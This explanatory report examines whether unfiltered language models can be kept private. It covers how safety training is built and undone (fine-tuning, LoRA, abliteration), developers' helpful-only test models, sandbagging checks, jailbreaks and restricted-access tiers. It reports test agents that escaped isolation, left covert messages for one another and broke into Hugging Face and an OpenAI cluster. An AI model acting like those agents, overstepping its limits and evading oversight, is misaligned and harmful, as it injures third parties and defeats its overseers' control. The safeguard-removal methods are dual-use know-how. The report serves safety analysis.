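# Whether unfiltered language models can be kept private, and how cheaply safety training is undone

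## What an unfiltered model is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. A model that does not decline such requests is commonly called "unfiltered". Developers have unfiltered models because they must build one before they can train it to refuse. Outsiders make their own from weights that developers have published. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it, so most disputes about unfiltered models are about who has which weights.

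### From raw text to a public service

The Olmo 3 family is a useful example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published the intermediate versions that companies tend to keep private. Training began with pretraining, in which a program shows the model text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of this, then 100 billion tokens of material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, then long documents. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point in training. The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, before any training to follow instructions or to refuse.

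A base model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed GPT-3's failings partly to its training, which taught it only to predict the next word. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. Newer base models still do this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares two versions of a small recent model from the French company Mistral. Given the same question, the base version treats it as text to complete, while the instruction-trained version answers it.

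The difference between base models and chat models has shrunk a little, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that nobody can rule out chatbot output in the training text of recent base models such as Llama's. Today's base models probably follow requests more readily than GPT-3 did.

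The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset. The Allen Institute first trained Olmo 3 on requests paired with good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A model trained both to give good answers and to handle harmful requests this way is called safety-tuned.

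Olmo 3's instruction data mixes examples that teach the model to follow instructions with examples that teach it to refuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used this data in its experiments, reports that about 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations, or 7%, were safety examples. Its experiments also used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, of which 26,000 were safety examples. A model that follows every instruction and has never learned to refuse, or has had its refusals removed, is called a helpful-only model. Because the training examples are mixed, developers don't get one as a by-product. They have to leave out the safety examples or remove the refusals afterwards.

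All of this takes much less time than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that, for the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, the base model took about 47 days to train and everything after it took about 9, on a cluster of up to 1,024 high-end processors. They put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million.

In the last step, the developer loads the finished weights onto its own servers and offers the model to the public as a service, through a website or a programming interface. It also adds system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the weights: classifiers that scan requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, and checks on who holds an account. *From Tokens To Agents* describes ChatGPT as a GPT model with fixed background instructions, safety filters and some other components added.

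A model is closed if people can use it only through such a service, run by the developer or a licensed host. It is open-weight if anyone may download the weights. Olmo 3 has a public demo and downloads for every stage of training. Such downloads let *Represented but misread* (2026) follow Olmo and another open family, Apertus, from one checkpoint to the next. Most open-weight developers publish less. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without the base version.

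### How Meta taught Llama 2 to refuse

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's safety training in unusual detail. The paper is old, but the basic order of work has not changed. OpenAI used a newer method for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, and it too taught refusals after pretraining. Meta did no extra filtering of toxic material from Llama 2's pretraining text, because it wanted the base model to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech and believed the model would then need fewer safety examples later. The base model was therefore trained on a lot of toxic text, and Meta used three techniques to keep such material out of the final model's answers.

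Meta began safety training with demonstrations. Annotators wrote requests they thought would draw out bad answers about crime, hateful or self-destructive behaviour, or medical, legal and financial advice, and then wrote the answers the model should give. Meta fine-tuned the model on these along with ordinary examples. It needed only a few thousand demonstrations, because the model soon wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator did.

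Meta then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a provocative request, compared answers from the model and picked the safer one. Those choices trained a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. Its training minimises a loss for each comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y<sub>c</sub>* the answer the annotator chose, *y<sub>r</sub>* the one the annotator rejected, *r* the score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Meta built separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two are in tension and a single score might fail to distinguish them. It then used the scores in two ways. In the first, the model wrote several answers to a request and trained on the best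 of them. In the second, an algorithm adjusted the weights directly to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta applied the first method only to its largest model and trained the smaller ones on that model's best answers, a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The third technique, context distillation, uses the fact that a model gives safer answers when a request comes with a preface such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". Meta collected the model's answers to requests with the preface, then trained it to give the same answers without the preface. This could make good answers vague and preachy, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the old one.

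The training had a large effect. Touvron and colleagues show an early version of the chat model writing a scam email on request and the final version declining. On a standard test of toxic language, 24.6% of the biggest base model's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. The training also led to some needless refusals, about 0.05% on ordinary requests and much more on a set of 210 innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as one for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

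To see how much safety data was enough, Meta trained six variants of Llama 2 with the same helpfulness data and between 0% and 100% of the safety data. Safety scores rose steeply as the amount of safety data increased, while helpfulness scores stayed level. The 0% variant was in effect a helpful-only model. It is not on Meta's list of released models, which has only the base and chat versions.

These three techniques change which answers are likely, but they don't delete what the model learned in pretraining. They adjust the same weights that hold everything else, so anyone who can train the model further can adjust them again. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at most make this burdensome.

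### Three things that go by the name "unfiltered"

A mild request in Llama 2's training material shows how filtered and unfiltered models differ. A user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator declines, calls vulgar or hurtful language unacceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead.

A base model would continue the text. It might add another sentence to the request, write a page of strangers insulting each other, or, with luck, produce a decent roast. Users can get better results by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is what they want, but that takes some skill.

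A model that follows instructions without refusing would write the roast. Helpful-only models do this, and so do stripped models, which are safety-tuned models whose refusals someone has removed by changing the weights. The two may look the same to a user.

People also call a safety-tuned model "unfiltered" when it runs on a server with its system-level safeguards switched off. Llama 2-Chat in that condition would probably still decline the roast, because it learned to decline in training. Switching off the safeguards makes a difference only where the model was willing to answer and a classifier or human reviewer would have intervened. From here on, "unfiltered model" refers only to base, helpful-only and stripped models.

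Some models don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a developer can train a model to follow instructions but do little to make it refuse harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested an official instruction-trained release from Mistral and found that it complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. So its refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, was around 30% before anyone had modified it.

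### Why a downloaded copy stays out

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's open-weight release of gpt-oss-120b later that year, which OpenAI could not reverse. When they wrote, the model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month.

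Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's copy, so the developer can replace that copy for everyone at once or shut an account. Downloading an open-weight model puts a second copy on someone else's machine, where it runs without contact with the developer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release, attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. The download also doesn't include the developer's system-level safeguards. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

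*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people who hold copies install it. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will not. The paper calls open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

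### The claim and its premises

The claim under test is that nobody can keep unfiltered models private for long, because safety training comes off so cheaply. It rests on three premises:

1. AI companies hold unfiltered models.
2. The companies, or people whom they choose, can use those models privately.
3. Outsiders can make equivalents cheaply.

A company that has built a safety-tuned model has also had the base model it was trained from, so the first premise is true in its weakest form. That doesn't settle whether companies also make helpful-only models, which are far more usable, but Llama 2's 0% variant shows that at least one did so in passing. The second premise is about access, meaning which employees, testers or customers can use the unfiltered model and who monitors them.

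The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which needs two qualifications. First, "equivalents" may mean models that are equally willing or models that are equally able. A low refusal rate shows only that a model is willing. Its ability to do harm depends on uplift, the help it gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources, and uplift is much harder to measure. Second, the best downloadable models are slightly behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months.

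The low cost of undoing safety training excludes the cost of pretraining, which someone else has already paid. Pretraining the largest Llama 2 took 1.7 million processor-hours. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of that model's chat version for under $200 of computing, which was possible only because Meta had given the model away. Running the modified model also costs money, and Tse and colleagues expect this cost to limit misuse of the very largest open-weight models mainly to well-resourced groups.

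Outsiders can get an unfiltered model in two ways. One is to fine-tune a base model to follow instructions, using examples that contain no refusals. A base model has no safety training to remove, but the builder has to teach it how to act as an assistant as well as to comply with requests. Meta found that tens of thousands of examples were enough for this first round of instruction training (it stopped at 27,540), and an outsider can have another model write them to save time.

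They can instead start from a finished, safety-tuned model and remove its refusals. This leaves less to change because the model is already a good assistant. They can fine-tune it further, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. Or they can use abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without further training.

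The choice depends on what the developer has published. Qwen 3 32B was released without its base version, so only the second route is available. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights unless the weights leak, but some developers sell fine-tuning as a service on their own servers, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that removed a closed model's protections that way.

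## Unfiltered models inside AI companies

Anthropic deliberately makes helpful-only models and reports on them in its system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model.

### Helpful-only models in the developers' own documents

Anthropic made more than one unfiltered version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes testing several checkpoints for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research without human direction. Some of the checkpoints had gone through broad safety training, and one was the candidate for release. Several others were helpful-only, meaning models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed".

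Anthropic has continued to use helpful-only models in its tests. In July 2026, it used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, and in September it ran the same test with a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes the version used in this test as a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". A model with this label may still have some safety training, since "reduced" is weaker than "removed".

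OpenAI's recent documents are less explicit. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had been testing the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It ran them without the classifiers that block high-risk hacking requests in its public products. This shows that OpenAI runs versions that refuse less than the ones it sells, at least on cybersecurity, but not that they would comply with everything or that OpenAI changed the weights to get them. The company has tested such versions since at least GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) compared the released model with an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had not yet put through the later safety work.

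It is harder to tell whether Google DeepMind keeps any helpful-only models. Its apparent answer to a survey on internal safeguards, described below, is consistent with either possibility.

### Why the tests need a model that does not refuse

A test of dangerous capabilities is supposed to measure what a model can do, but a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Suppose a model gets 100 hacking tasks, refuses 90 and completes 8 of the other 10. It scores 8%. Without its refusals it might complete 80 of the 100, or far fewer if the 10 it attempted were the easy ones.

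A user may find a wording that gets past a model's refusals, and someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that tested only the refusing model would have to assume that its safety training would hold before concluding that the model was safe.

In Anthropic's test of influence campaigns, the fully trained Opus 5 refused to take part, so the test could not measure its skill. The helpful-only version did take part, and Anthropic found it well below the level needed to run such an operation by itself. Tests of later models show a rough trend, with the helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 doing better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. This comparison would have been impossible if each model had refused.

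Removing refusals can also change a model in other ways, so a helpful-only version isn't necessarily the most capable one. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on questions about weapons and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. It therefore used the highest score any snapshot achieved in each area, and it ran every snapshot several times in tests where the model acts over many steps. Taking the best of many results tends to overstate what any one snapshot can do, which is safer here than understating it. Even so, a better test or a more skilled user might get more out of the same model than the highest score suggests.

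A model may also underperform on purpose without openly refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the card, quotes Anthropic's description of its check for this. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only snapshot, and had a model search them for refusals or deliberate underperformance. The commentary is sceptical because the check depends on the tested model revealing in its visible reasoning that it is holding back. Anthropic thought a model might sometimes sandbag without revealing it, but was unlikely to hide it every time. That seems reasonable for current models, but it is an assumption about the behaviour being tested.

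These results inform decisions about release. Anthropic's specialist teams write a report on what the model can do, another internal team criticises it, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide what level of protection the model requires. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards because it judged that the model could help with known chemical or biological weapons, though not with new kinds. It can also release the same underlying model with different safeguards for different customers, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

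Some tests with reduced safeguards use a safety-tuned model rather than a helpful-only one. In its coding and computer-use tests of Opus 5.5, Anthropic used the normal safety-tuned weights without the additional safeguards it applies in production. That version still refused some malicious requests, but at the lowest rate of the models compared.

### Who may use them

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published survey questions to OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their internal safeguards. One question asked what they require when they deploy a frontier model broadly among their own staff. Companies could tick any of several measures, including:

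- restricting helpful-only models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, for a limited time
- logging everything that goes into and comes out of internal use, and keeping it for at least 30 days
- analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, such as harmful use
- monitoring outputs live and automatically replacing suspicious ones

Among xAI, Z.ai and Anthropic, two companies ticked the restriction on helpful-only models. One of them also ticked logging. The other also ticked protections against misuse while the model is running, but not logging. The third company seems to have left the question blank.

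OpenAI ticked none of the options and referred to its previous answer, which cited its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development once a model has reached, or is forecast to reach, a "Critical" level of capability, and OpenAI said it had no such model at the time. It didn't mention helpful-only models or logs in that answer. Google DeepMind appears to have answered that its approach was "nuanced" and "rigorous" and varied with the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use. No company ticked either the analysis of all internal interactions or live monitoring.

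A company may have a safeguard even if it left that box unticked. OpenAI has since said that before July 2026 it was already monitoring the reasoning of its models in a large majority of internal coding work, though nothing in its survey answer indicated this. Where a company did tick a box, the only evidence is its own claim about its rules. The survey also had no questions about how many people had applied for access or how many the company had turned down.

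Answers to the neighbouring questions suggest that rules for internal use vary a lot. One company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release. Of the three companies that said when outside experts test a new model, one said before broad internal use, one said after, and one said only certain tests came before it. At some companies, many employees may therefore be using a model before any outsider has examined it. These answers concern new models in general, and most of those employees presumably use a safety-tuned version.

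### Base models for outside researchers

Developers have sometimes let outsiders use an unfiltered model without giving them the weights. OpenAI never published GPT-4's base model, but it has let some researchers send requests to the model on its servers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated conflict in which language models, including this one, played the leaders of invented countries. The base model chose the most severe actions, including nuclear strikes, more often than the safety-tuned models did.

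This research is useful because comparing a model with its base model helps show what later training changed. It is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a missing refusal is, since a base model may continue the scenario as if it were fiction.

OpenAI kept the weights throughout. A developer can therefore let more people use an unfiltered model without more people getting a copy, as long as its servers are secure and the chosen users don't share their accounts.

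### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. It had connected them to tools and let them work as agents, carrying out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, without internet access, but some escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

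OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was never meant for release and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere and left messages for one another in a place OpenAI had not intended for communication. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

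The agents concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. No person had told them to attack the company. Some agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One described the activity as clearly unethical and dropped out. Another noted that its instructions did not cover someone else's real systems, but continued after a fellow agent posted a message to go ahead. So these models kept some tendency to decline, but it was unreliable.

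Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not applied its production safeguards to these tests or run the system that monitors models' reasoning on them. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related failure in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on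 them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI had called switching off the filters an inadequate practice. In its own statement, OpenAI said only that it had intentionally left the safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability, and that the incident showed a need for stronger protections during tests.

OpenAI has moved risky work into more isolated environments, restricted internet access and tightened control over who can reach model weights. It now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. These changes don't require OpenAI to stop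 running tests with reduced refusals, and hacking ability would be hard to measure without those tests.

It is less clear how much the missing refusals were to blame. They were necessary, since a model that declined all hacking would not have started the test. But OpenAI's explanation focuses on other faults, particularly that training had rewarded the research model for cheating and that the model kept going on hopeless tasks. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. OpenAI was measuring its own product after the event, but the result suggests that much of the protection lay outside the weights.

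### Private weights, public effects

OpenAI has reported nothing to suggest that anyone outside the company obtained the research model's weights. It says only a small number of its personnel had used the model, for internal research. Because OpenAI still controlled the copies, it was able to shut down work with that family of models and lock down the weights by 23 July. It then found one more checkpoint of the family and shut it down on 29 July.

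The incident is poor evidence that nobody can keep unfiltered models private. The model affected the outside world, but an agent needs only a connection to do that, and its weights can stay inside the company. Hugging Face did not end up with an unfiltered model, and as far as is known, neither did anyone else. The incident is much better evidence that a private model can still do harm. A company could secure its weights perfectly and still cause damage by running a capable model, with few safeguards, in a badly isolated test.

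However, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI doesn't describe this as an attempt to take weights, but the incident shows that a developer's internal barriers have to withstand the models it is testing as well as outside thieves. OpenAI later tightened access to weights, which suggests that it saw a connection between the incident and the security of its weights.

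### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know a lot about the incident because Hugging Face, the company the models attacked, found the intrusion independently and published its own technical account. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the incident, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while exploring what it could do. His description matches OpenAI's account of models fixated on a test.

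OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risk, to investigate the agents' behaviour independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced 91 pages of analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the agents' takeover of the OpenAI cluster on 19 July, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about those events. Outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired them.

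Routine work with helpful-only models leaves even less for outsiders to examine. System cards establish that such models exist, since a company has little reason to invent them, and include some of the test results. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both tested Opus 4.6, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report on the capabilities of Anthropic's newest model. Outside evaluations like these can confirm or challenge a developer's claims about a model's abilities, but they don't reveal how many helpful-only checkpoints the company has kept, which employees can access them, or what those employees have asked.

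### Do staff use them freely?

Many people suspect that those inside AI companies can use unrestricted models as they like, while the public gets a version that refuses. Some evidence supports the claim about insiders. Helpful-only models exist, certain employees use them, and the survey found at least one company with no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI's failure to monitor its riskiest tests also shows that a company can monitor ordinary work closely and still fail to monitor work where it has removed the safeguards.

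There is less evidence that employees can use unfiltered models freely. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that staff must apply for access to helpful-only models and get it only for a limited time. OpenAI's research model had few users, although "internal-only" meant that OpenAI did not plan to release it, not that it was helpful-only. Developers document using unfiltered models for tests and research, and their published accounts describe no employee using one for private purposes.

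That last fact is less reassuring than it sounds. If an employee asked a helpful-only model for something improper and kept the answer private, the only trace might be in the company's logs, and only one company in the survey said it kept complete logs for at least 30 days. Most likely, companies allow access only for particular jobs and enforce that limit with varying care. Some companies may let staff in general use these models freely, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

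Models that refuse less can also serve an urgent and lawful purpose. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's investigators had to use open models during the attack because closed ones refused to answer their questions about hacking. OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives selected defenders wider access to its models for cybersecurity work.

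## Mythos 5 and Astra: fewer safeguards for selected users

The programme that admitted Hugging Face is part of a wider practice in which a developer trains one model, offers it to the public with strict safeguards, and gives vetted customers a version with looser ones. Both versions are closed, so customers never receive the weights.

### One set of weights, several products

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations. Anthropic describes them in its system card as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and building frontier language models. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. When programmers connect to the model directly,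 a flagged request is blocked and they are told why, unless they have set up a fallback.

The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Anything suspicious goes to a second language model trained to judge such cases, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

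Mythos 5 runs without these cyber safeguards. Anthropic also said in its launch announcement that it planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, and therefore the same safety training. Only the safeguards around the model differ, so it is not an unfiltered model in the sense used so far. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, its successor, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The system card for 5.1 describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another, but the first description fits the test results better.

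Even so, the safety training does little to limit the model's hacking. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It divides an attack into 16 steps, from causing a crash to running the attacker's own code. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.4 steps and managed to run its own code on more than half of the flaws. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns, but nobody in this test was trying to evade them.

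So in cybersecurity, most of the difference between Fable 5, the public product, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, lies outside the weights. Someone who stole the weights would have something like Mythos 5 before doing any work to remove refusals.

### Where the classifiers draw the line

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

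| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests for a client, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
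| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, studying logs after an attack | Allow |

The tiers exist because of the work in the second row. A company that pays experts to break into its own network wants them to do what a criminal would do. The two cases differ in who is doing the work and whether the owner agreed to it, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't establish either. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for the public until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows are legitimate.

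### What Mythos 5 could do without safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in one of the company's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

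Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also believes that, without safeguards, the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a small sample, and no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

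Anthropic ran that exercise on the finished Mythos 5. For the tests of weapons-related help, it used an earlier helpful-only version, so those findings show what the weights can do rather than what a Mythos customer would get on request. Anthropic expected the two versions to be about equally capable in risky areas but did not compare them directly.

### Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test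 too, and found and used two previously unreported flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI's safeguards combine refusal training, classifiers and later detection of abuse. For Astra, it put more work into refusal training. When tested on a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI loosens restrictions for some customers, but it also tightens them for accounts it considers risky, so that the model refuses more of their requests.

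OpenAI first gave the full hacking abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. The V8 results above reflect that tier, not the public product.

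*Path to Astra* does not specify whether these users get different weights, looser classifiers or both. OpenAI has changed the weights for such customers before. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests, as TestingCatalog described when OpenAI expanded its programme. GPT-5.4-Cyber is closer to a helpful-only model than Mythos 5 is, though only in security.

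### How the companies check their customers

OpenAI's expansion covered thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and tied higher tiers to authentication. Individuals could apply through ChatGPT. Trusted users must still follow the ordinary rules, and OpenAI said when announcing the programme that they may not steal data, make or spread malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised testing.

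Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a smaller group, the cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, and consulted the US government about widening access. By November 2026 organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that corporate customers outside the cyber programme can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. This gives them much of the defensive benefit without direct access.

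An Indian company's announcement shows how little outsiders can learn about who has access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2 cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Data Ingenious, an email and software provider in Jaipur, had gained access in November. Each member's tier determines which security uses Anthropic allows, but the company did not disclose its tier, which employees could use the model or what they had done with it. Its chief executive wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers", but the company's press release said the rollout was still subject to technical validation.

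Vetting an organisation also doesn't establish what someone with its password will ask the model to do, and attackers lie about their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, partly by telling the model that the group worked for a legitimate security firm. The group used an ordinary service, not a restricted tier, but the same lie might work better on a model with fewer safeguards around it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

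Much therefore depends on monitoring. From June, Anthropic kept all requests and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of that class for 30 days, to look for attacks spread over many conversations. Many business customers were used to having nothing kept, and some objected. In November, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported that these customers could now store the data themselves, with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time and alerts both Anthropic and the customer if it finds a problem, but only the customer can read the conversation, and the customer decides what to do. This is reasonable for a bank worried about confidentiality, but it is a weak check on a customer that misuses the model or whose staff do.

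People can also misuse a closed service by training a competing model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude in what it calls authoritarian countries. The resulting models need not copy Claude's refusals, which is why Fable 5 has a classifier to detect distillation.

### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

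The cause was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had used to make Fable 5 identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that if so narrow a finding were generally enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would halt across the industry.

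Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check the result. Part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

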